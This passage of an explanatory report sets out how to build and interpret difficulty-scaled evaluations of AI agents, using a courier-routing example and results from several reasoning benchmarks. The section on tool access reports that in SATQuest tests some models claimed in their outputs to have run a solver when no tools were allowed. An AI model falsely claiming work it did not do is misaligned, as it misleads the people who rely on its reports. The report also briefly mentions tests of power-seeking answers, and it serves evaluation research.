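Planting is most useful for instances too large for a complete solver to check. Language models working without code fail on much smaller instances, so evaluators can usually draw those at random and check them with a solver. On a courier map, planting would mean choosing a route and giving its roads low weights, but an agent could then find the route by following the low-weight roads.

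### Checkable answers and unsolvable partners

The agent should have to produce something that a program can check. On a solvable courier map, the simulator carries out each drive and counts the attempt as a success only if the van reaches all 12 customers, so the agent cannot pass by stating that a route exists.

Each solvable instance also needs an unsolvable partner, because a real dispatcher has to recognise a round that no van can complete. At level 14, the solvable version has 6% more charge than the most energy-efficient route needs, and its partner has 6% less. The agent should declare the partner impossible before it starts driving. Both versions get harder as the level rises, because the agent has to estimate the minimum charge more precisely to tell them apart.

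There is no short proof that a round is impossible, so a correct refusal may be a guess. The evaluator should therefore report success on solvable maps, correct refusals, and the share of pairs in which both answers are right (the ADR described earlier). The success curve uses only the solvable maps.

The charge figure alone must not reveal whether a puzzle is solvable. If the most efficient route on every map used 100 units, any van with less than 100 would obviously be stuck. Multiplying the van's charge and all the charge requirements on its map by the same random factor removes this clue. The evaluator can then test whether a simple statistical model predicts solvability from the charge figure alone.

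### Wording and interface

The names, the order of the facts and the style of the prompt should vary within every hardness level. Otherwise, a result may apply to only one way of writing the task. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same SAT formulas in mathematical notation, in the shorter numeric format that solvers read, and as two kinds of story about friends and cookies. Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, were less accurate at finding solutions in the numeric format than in mathematical notation, by 9 and 10 points respectively.

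In *seqBench*, shuffling the facts about a maze made little difference, but adding as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones lowered the success of Gemini 2.5 Flash from over 70% to about 20%. For the courier maps, the evaluator could shuffle the table, rename the customers and write three versions of the instructions, using each version equally often at every level. The amount of irrelevant text should stay constant.

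The interface also has to stay fixed. Kaesberg and colleagues tested eight models on the same 500 puzzles, asking once for a complete answer and once for one move at a time. Answering one move at a time raised some weaker models' scores by up to 5.4 points, mainly because it prevented formatting errors, and lowered some stronger models' scores by up to 5.6 points. When the models could also undo moves, gpt-oss-120b reached the end of more puzzles but solved fewer of them correctly.

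### The budget

A limit on tokens or steps can itself cause a sharp drop in performance. The evaluator should set the same limit at every difficulty level and separately count the runs that reach it. Kaesberg and colleagues allowed 100 steps and reported that 3.9% of episodes hit the limit, mostly while the model was undoing moves without making progress. They also separately counted dead ends, where no legal move remained.

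*BeyondBench* shrinks a problem by a fifth if the expected answer would use more than 85% of the model's token limit, and repeats this until the answer fits. It also flags responses that come close to the limit. Shrinking the problem avoids impossible questions, but it changes the problem's size, which is often the hardness parameter. An evaluator who measures success by difficulty level should keep the problem at its original level and report that the expected answer is too long.

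A courier run needs at least 12 drives. The evaluator might allow 60 tool calls and 50,000 tokens per run. Failures on solvable maps might be sorted by whether the van ran out of charge, the model wrongly refused, or the run reached a limit. If more than a few percent of runs reach a limit at any level, the evaluator can repeat that level with four times the budget to see whether the curve moves.

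### Access to code and solvers

An agent that can run code could write the exact route-finding program and succeed at every level. The evaluation would then measure whether the agent recognises the problem and copies the costs correctly, and spare charge would no longer be a useful hardness parameter.

The *BeyondBench* results show how much this decision matters. The table gives average accuracy across its three suites.

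| Model | Without tools | With all tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 led the much smaller GPT-5-nano by almost 29 points without tools, but by less than two with them. Mixing the two conditions can also reverse a ranking. On the hard suite, the main leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 71.7% and gpt-oss-120b at 59.4%, but GPT-5 used tools to get that score and reached only 50.3% without them.

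The company should test the agent with the tools it will have at work. If these include code, a better hardness parameter might be how many of the costs the agent has to extract from emails and road notices. A second test without code would still show what happens if the agent fails to use its tools. The evaluator should also read the logs, because when problems got difficult in the *SATQuest* tests, some models' outputs included claims of having run a solver, although the tests allowed no tools.

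### Sampling around the transition

The evaluator does not know in advance at which levels the agent will fail, so they should start with a small, coarse sweep. Twenty courier maps at each of levels 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, with one run per map, would be enough. If the agent succeeds on nearly every map at level 11 and almost none at level 17, the evaluator should use the remaining runs on the levels in between.

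Suppose the agent's true success curve is a logistic curve with its transition point at level 14 and a scale of 1:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^((x − 14)/1))

The agent succeeds 90% of the time at level 11.8 and 10% of the time at level 16.2, so the width is 4.4 levels. For the company, this means the agent is fairly dependable with 8.2% spare charge and nearly useless with 3.8%.

| Level | Spare charge | True success rate | 95% margin, 100 runs |
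|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9% | 95% | ±4 points |
| 12 | 8% | 88% | ±6 |
| 13 | 7% | 73% | ±9 |
| 14 | 6% | 50% | ±10 |
| 15 | 5% | 27% | ±9 |
| 16 | 4% | 12% | ±6 |
| 17 | 3% | 5% | ±4 |

These margins assume 100 independent runs. With 20 maps and five runs each, the margin at level 14 could be as wide as 22 points, because repeats on the same map may add no information. Measuring pass^k still requires repeats, so a reasonable compromise is 50 maps with two runs each at every level, and 20 runs on a few maps near the transition point.

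Doubling the level each time would miss almost all of the transition. At levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, this agent would succeed on practically every run up to level 8 and on 12% at level 16. Curves with widths of 1.1 and 5.5 levels would both fit those results. If the narrower curve were right, the agent would be dependable until spare charge fell to about 5%, whereas under the wider one its success rate would drop below 90% at about 9%.

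*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* defines the point of collapse as where accuracy falls most steeply. On a logistic curve, this is the transition point, but it is hard to read directly from noisy data. The courier agent's success rate falls by 23 points between levels 13 and 14 and by the same amount between 14 and 15. With 100 runs per level, each drop has a margin of error of about 13 points, so which one looks steeper depends on chance. Fitting one curve to all the levels makes better use of the data.

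### Fitting the success curve

Real agents do not reach exactly 100% on easy tasks or fall to exactly 0% on hard ones, so the curve needs two more numbers:

P(success) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^((x − m)/s))

Here m is the midpoint and s is the scale. The floor is the success rate of an agent that only guesses. It is 50% for a yes-or-no question with balanced answers, 25% for ADR, and close to zero when the agent must complete a courier route with little spare charge. The ceiling is below 100% if the agent sometimes makes mistakes unrelated to hardness, such as naming a customer who does not exist.

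Leaving out the ceiling can make a sharp transition look gradual. Suppose the courier agent makes a careless mistake on 5% of runs at every level. A plain logistic curve with the same midpoint would need a scale of about 2, twice the true value, to give a 95% success rate at level 8. The evaluator can estimate the ceiling from 100 or more runs at very easy levels.

With a floor or a ceiling, success at the midpoint is no longer exactly 50%. An evaluator should report the midpoint, scale, floor and ceiling, along with the hardness level at which raw success crosses the rate the company needs.

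If the floor and ceiling are known, 100 independent runs at each of levels 11 to 17 would be enough to estimate the courier agent's transition point to within about 0.2 levels and its width to within about 0.6. Runs at the midpoint help to locate it but add almost nothing to the estimate of the width, which depends mostly on levels where success is roughly 10% or 90%.

### Comparing the curve with accumulated error

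The evaluator should compare the logistic curve with the compounding formula, because a logistic curve can fit well without being the right description. In *seqBench*, the compounding formula e^(−L/L₀) fits the success rate well, where L is the number of actions in the solution. Ramezanali and colleagues describe the results as a collapse beyond a certain length for each model, but the curve they fitted has no such cutoff and falls from the first action. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, L₀ was 85.7, which implies 89% success at 10 actions, 50% at 59 and 10% at 197.

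Every courier route has 12 drives, so a constant error rate per drive would give the same success rate at every level. If the success rate falls, errors must become more likely as spare charge shrinks. In the simplest model of this, the chance of a fatal error on each drive grows by the same factor at each level. If that chance is 1.1% at level 12 and 5.6% at level 14, the model matches the logistic curve at both levels.

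| Level | Logistic curve | Rising error rate per drive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88% | 88% |
| 13 | 73% | 74% |
| 14 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 27% | 19% |
| 16 | 12% | 1% |

No realistic number of runs at levels 12 to 14 could distinguish the two curves. At level 16, one curve predicts about 12 successes in 100 runs and the other predicts about 1. The evaluator can therefore fit both curves to levels 11 to 14, write down what each predicts for levels 15 to 17, and only then test those levels on new maps. The order matters because someone who chooses the curve after seeing all the results can nearly always find one that fits.

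The written prediction should specify the number of runs, the budget, the scoring rule, the result that would count against each curve, and a range for the predicted success rate. With 100 runs at each of levels 11 to 14, the logistic prediction for level 16 would range from about 6% to 24%, and more runs at those levels would narrow it. Even a correct logistic prediction would not establish the mechanism, because differences in difficulty between maps could also produce some successes at high levels. Repeated runs on the same maps would help detect this.

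### Existing adjustable benchmarks

Evaluators can borrow from four existing benchmarks, each of which meets some of these requirements.

| | *SATQuest* | *seqBench* | *BeyondBench* | *PlanningBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SAT formulas | Mazes with locked doors | 44 arithmetic, sequence and logic tasks | Over 30 kinds of workplace and travel planning |
| What makes a task harder | More variables and clauses | Longer path in a maze of fixed size | Usually a larger problem | More demanding constraints |
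| Who checks the answer | A SAT solver | A program | A program | A language model with a checklist |
| Unsolvable tasks | Paired with solvable ones | None | None | Some, unpaired |
| Changes in surface form | Four formats | Order of facts, irrelevant facts | New labels and symbols | Not separated from the task |
| Tools | None | None | With and without | None |

*SATQuest* has the best method for pairing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. It generates an unsatisfiable formula, then flips literals until the formula becomes satisfiable. A model gets credit for a decision only if it judges both versions correctly. But the benchmark always uses four clauses per variable, so density never changes. As the number of variables increases from 3 to 16, the formula's length and the number of possible assignments grow together. The clauses also vary in length, so the ratio of 4 cannot be compared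 with the 3-SAT threshold.

*seqBench* comes closest to changing one thing at a time, and its 40 mazes per path length, with five runs each, are a good example of how to sample. It measures how long a model can continue without a mistake, and Ramezanali and colleagues describe the search as minimal. An evaluator who wants to test tight constraints would need to vary a different parameter.

*PlanningBench* has the most realistic tasks and the least control over hardness. Its generator adds harder constraints whenever a particular small model solves a task completely, so the difficulty depends partly on that model. Prompt length also varies. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 64.0% of the tasks with the shortest prompts and 50.6% of those with the longest.

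That model met 92% of checklist items but satisfied the whole checklist on only 63% of tasks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models handle local requirements better than a complete plan. But a model that met each of five independent items 92% of the time would meet all five only 66% of the time, so all-or-nothing scoring could produce most of the gap. A company could use *PlanningBench* to find a type of task that resembles its own work, then build a version with one adjustable constraint and a program to check the answers.

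## Whether such an evaluation can predict failures in deployment

The courier company now has a success curve for its agent, but the curve comes from generated maps. The company wants to know how often the agent will fail on real rounds, and whether the failure rate could jump without warning. Using the curve to answer these questions relies on five premises:

1. Each real task has a value of the hardness parameter that the company can measure.
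2. Success falls steeply as that value rises.
3. The transition point stays in the same place when the wording, the scaffold or the model version changes.
4. The company knows how the values are spread in actual use.
5. The parameter, and not something else, drives the failures.

### How a small drift multiplies failures

Suppose all five premises hold. The courier agent's success curve is logistic, with its transition point at level 14 and a scale of 1. The levels of real rounds are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of 10, the level at which a van has 10% more charge than it needs. The company predicts the overall failure rate by averaging the failure rates at all levels, weighting each by the share of real rounds at that level.

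| Average level | Average spare charge | Rounds that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.4% |
| 11 | 9% | 9.7% |
| 12 | 8% | 19% |
| 13 | 7% | 33% |

If the average level rises from 10 to 12, the failure rate rises from about 4% to about 19%, although the agent has not changed. That rise corresponds to a fall in spare charge from 10% to 8%, which is a loss of less than 2% of a van's charge and could easily be caused by cold weather. A dispatcher with 25 rounds a day would see about five failures a day instead of one, and might conclude that the agent had stopped working properly.

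When the average difficulty is level 10, the hardest 9% of rounds, those above level 12, produce almost half of the failures. When the average is level 12, half of all rounds are above level 12.

The size of the jump depends on how steep the curve is. An agent with a scale of 3 and a transition point at about level 19.6 would also fail on 4.4% of rounds at first, but the same drift would raise its failure rate only to about 8%.

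### The precedent of running-time prediction

Algorithm researchers have worked on a similar prediction problem for more than two decades. An early example is *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, in which Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham studied how long the commercial optimiser CPLEX took to find the winning bids in nine kinds of auction problem. The method is to run a solver on many instances, compute features of each one, and fit a statistical model that predicts the logarithm of the running time from those features.

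*Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) describes 138 features of SAT formulas, including the numbers of variables and clauses, statistics on how clauses share variables, and the results of short trial runs by other solvers.

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) tested such models on 11 algorithms and 35 collections of instances. On a mixture of formulas from SAT competitions, the running times of the solver Minisat varied by almost six orders of magnitude, and the best model's typical error was less than a factor of 3. The table shows this model's typical error on four narrower collections.

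| Formulas | Features that cost almost nothing to compute | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | factor of 6.6 | factor of 2.3 |
| Industrial | factor of 8.7 | factor of 3.3 |
| Hardware verification | factor of 12.6 | factor of 1.5 |
| Software verification | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.2 |

Even rough predictions are useful. SATzilla is a program that predicts how long several solvers would take on a problem and runs the one it expects to be fastest. Its predictions were often wrong by up to a factor of ten, yet it won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 SAT competitions. A company could use a similarly rough forecast to decide which tasks to give to an agent and which to a person.

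These figures have a serious limit as a precedent for deployment, because Hutter and colleagues tested each model on new formulas from the same collections as its training formulas. A company's real tasks may be of a kind the model was not trained on.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues tested whether a model trained on small formulas could make predictions about larger ones from the same random generator. They trained a very simple model on random 100-variable formulas near the satisfiability threshold, then used it to predict whether larger formulas were satisfiable. It was right more than 65% of the time, with no sign of a decline up to 600 variables.

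The type of statistical model also affects predictions on unfamiliar instances. Ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features, sometimes made absurdly large or small predictions on mixed collections. Random forests, which average many decision trees, avoided this because they never predict a time outside the range in their training data. For the same reason, they cannot predict a slowdown worse than any in that data.

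### Measuring the hardness of real tasks

For each real delivery round, the courier company can compute the most efficient route and compare the charge that route needs with the charge in the van. This measures spare charge directly, but most jobs have no equivalent measure.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) offers a general substitute called ADeLe. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each task on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, from 0 to 5 and above. The researchers also estimate each tested model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a task that demands level 4.

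For more precise forecasts, they trained a random forest for each of 15 models to predict success from the ratings, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success is ranked as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

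| Questions tested | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the study after it was published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B, on tasks that were in the training data. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

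Few of the benchmarks involved agents, and results for agents are weaker. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) predicts the difficulty ranking of 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks before any agent attempts them. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with measured difficulty when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. The length of the task description alone gave correlations of about 0.1.

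They also showed that AUROC can be high even when predictions are poor. When they gave every task in a benchmark the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.81. Part of that score came from pooling strong and weak agents, which ADeLe avoids by scoring each model separately. But ADeLe's questions also came from many benchmarks, so its predictions could score above 0.5 just by separating hard benchmarks from easy ones.

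General ratings are therefore a weak basis for the drift calculation, which requires placing each task on the scale to within about one level. The calculation is much more reliable for jobs with a countable resource, a deadline or a limited number of slots, because the company can compute how tight that limit is for each task. General ratings can still help sort tasks with less compute. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, compared with 100 million for running each task ten times.

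### The steepness of the success curve

ADeLe's curves suggest that how steeply success falls depends on the ability tested. Success fell steeply, at about levels 3 to 4 for most models, as tasks required more attention and scanning, or a better sense of what the model did and did not know. It fell much more gradually as tasks required more knowledge of social science. The fitting method influenced these shapes, because Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight.

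Success declines gradually on METR's varied software tasks, but it fell abruptly in some of the tests that changed only one property at a time. The company therefore has to measure the width of the decline on its own kind of task.

If the curve were gradual, the same calculation could still predict failures. It would forecast a slow rise, which the company would have more time to notice.

### Changes of wording, scaffold or model

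Some predictive models also work on systems that were not in the data used to fit them. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks for new combinations of language model and scaffold by treating the two as separate features. Leyton-Brown and colleagues similarly predicted the running times of CPLEX, which has 76 adjustable settings, and the SAT solver SPEAR, which has 26. Their predictions for new combinations of settings on new instances had a typical error of about a factor of 3.

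In both cases, the new systems combined known parts in new ways. Leyton-Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical model cannot describe an algorithm that nobody has invented yet, and a newly trained language model is more like a new algorithm than an existing one with different settings. Even with the same model, renaming the variables in a formula or the facts in a planning task has sometimes greatly changed the success rate.

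A small shift in the transition point can more than double the failure rate. If the transition point moved from level 14 to level 13 after an update, the courier agent would fail on 9.7% of rounds instead of 4.4%, even if the rounds stayed the same.

To deal with this, the company could retest the agent on 100 new maps at level 14 before each change of model, prompt or scaffold takes effect. An agent whose transition point was still at level 14 would succeed on about 50 of them, while one whose point had moved to level 13 would succeed on about 27. The retest should use the wording of real dispatch orders, since a shift caused by the generated wording would not show up in a test that always used it.

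### The spread of tasks in use

A company that already does the job can estimate the spread from its records. For a new service, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) suggests a small trial release.

Predicting the failure rate requires knowing the spread of difficulty as well as the average. If real rounds still averaged level 10 but had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1.5, the predicted failure rate would be about 13%, three times as high. A trial in one quiet district could estimate the average correctly but get the spread wrong.

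Past records can also mislead because people change how they use a system. Jones and colleagues point out that users may put models to new uses as capabilities improve, and that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it. A dispatcher who comes to trust the courier agent might plan tighter rounds, so the agent's early success would cause the drift. The company can account for such changes by computing the spare charge for every round, updating the spread each week and repeating the calculation.

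### Rare failures in larger numbers of tasks

Failures can also appear after release without any drift, because a deployed system handles far more tasks than a test includes. If a failure has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on each query, a test of 900 queries has a 0.9% chance of revealing it. Over 90,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 59%.

The risk is often concentrated in a few queries. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate, for each test query, the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. In their data, the negative logarithm of the highest p falls roughly as a power of the number of queries.

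Suppose that the worst of 100 queries, meaning the one most likely to produce the behaviour, does so with probability e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million, and that the worst of 1,000 does so with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Ten times as many queries halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the probability will be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for the worst of 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would probably never see the behaviour, but could forecast that some users would.

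Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. The method also worked in tests of whether any of a large number of system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers, though these tests used multiple-choice questions.

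All of these forecasts assumed that test queries and later queries came from the same source. A company may need both the method, to predict what happens when the number of tasks grows, and the success curve, to predict what happens when the tasks get harder.

### Other causes of failure

On random 3-SAT formulas, density alone can predict satisfiability well. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that guessing "satisfiable" below the critical density of 4.26 and "unsatisfiable" above it was right for 96% of formulas with 400 variables and densities from 3.26 to 5.26. But at the critical density, the running times of one of the best solvers still varied by a factor of more than 100, which density cannot explain.

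Industrial formulas are a bigger problem for this premise. Solvers often finish industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables in seconds but fail on artificial ones with a few hundred. One reason is that industrial formulas can have a small backdoor, a set of variables that, once assigned correctly, lets a fast method such as unit propagation solve the rest. Gomes and Walsh report that the smallest backdoors in random 3-SAT formulas seem to contain about 30% of the variables, while one logistics planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables had a backdoor of only 12.

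A solver could try all 4,096 combinations of values for twelve variables almost instantly if those variables were already identified. A random formula of the same size would have a backdoor of about 2,100 variables, which have far too many combinations to try. Finding a small backdoor is hard in general, but restarts and good rules for choosing variables may help a solver find one.

Industrial formulas also tend to have groups of variables that share many clauses with one another and few with the rest of the formula. Other industrial formulas have many variables that are barely restricted. *Exploring the Computational Complexity of Uniform Random Sampling and SAT Counting* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) reviews two studies of formulas that describe which options in a configurable program can be combined. The first found no phase transition in formulas modelled on real ones. The second,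 on larger industrial examples, found that solvers almost never had to backtrack and that simplification alone solved some formulas.

The hardest density also depends on the solver's task. For random 3-SAT, Zeyen and colleagues found that counting all the solutions, or sampling them evenly, was hardest at about 2 clauses per variable, less than half the density at which finding one solution is hardest. In their abstract they report a transition for these tasks in real formulas, but in their introduction they suggest that there may be none.

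An evaluator could test whether the structure of real tasks matters by moving gradually from generated tasks to real ones. Gomes and Walsh describe morphing, a technique that mixes random and structured problems, and note that even a little randomness in a structured problem may mislead a solver's search. For the courier agent, the evaluator could replace a growing share of the random charge costs with costs from the company's own districts. If the transition point moved, the curve from random maps would not apply to real rounds.

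Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to hardness. In Mittal's experiments, 21% of runs included an output that the program could not read as a valid action. A courier agent with this fault would fail even with a nearly full battery. Krsteski and Meyer suggest investigating tasks whose measured difficulty is far from the prediction. A task that is harder than predicted may be impossible or wrongly graded, and one that is easier may have been in the model's training data.

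The success curve provides a direct test of this premise. If spare charge causes the failures and the average round is at level 10, about 47 of the next 100 failures should come from the 9% of rounds above level 12. If only about nine do, spare charge has little to do with why the agent fails, and the drift calculation is useless even if it predicts the overall failure rate correctly.

### Field tests and monitoring

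None of these studies compared a predicted transition point with failures in real use. Hutter and colleagues used held-out instances, the two studies of task difficulty used benchmarks, and Jones and colleagues simulated deployment with up to 100,000 generated queries for each substance. A field test would need a record of each real task's hardness and outcome, and a forecast written down before the hardness changed. The courier company could write its forecast in autumn and compare it with the winter's failures at each level of hardness.

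Monitoring requires fewer assumptions than prediction. A company that counts failures each day can detect the effect of a bad model update, a broken tool or harder tasks without knowing which is the cause. But it can react only after failures have occurred, and only if it can recognise them. It would quickly notice a stranded van but might not notice a wrongly settled insurance claim for months.

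Monitoring the hardness parameter can give an earlier warning than tracking failures alone. Suppose the average round drifts from level 10 to level 11, which raises the failure rate from 4.4% to 9.7%, and the company wants the change to be three standard errors in size before it acts. At 25 rounds a day, it needs about 140 rounds, or more than five days, to see the change in the failure rate, but only about 20 rounds, or less than a day, to see it in the average level. The company should still track failures as well, because a bad model update can cause them without changing the rounds.

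Checks during a run can warn of failure before it happens. Mittal recommends verifying individual steps wherever this takes little effort, because a monitor that looks only at final outcomes cannot detect that a run is going wrong. This fits the finding that agents often lose track of the state before they attempt an invalid action. For the courier agent, a program could recompute after each drive whether the remaining charge is enough to reach the remaining customers. If the round was possible at the start, the program would flag the choice that made it impossible as soon as the agent made it. The van could still drive at that point, and a dispatcher could send another van to the customers it could no longer reach.

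Jones and colleagues propose combining forecasting and monitoring by updating the forecast with live queries to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. Similarly, the courier company could use its success curve to recalculate the expected failure rate each night from the next day's planned rounds, and give the tightest rounds to a human planner.
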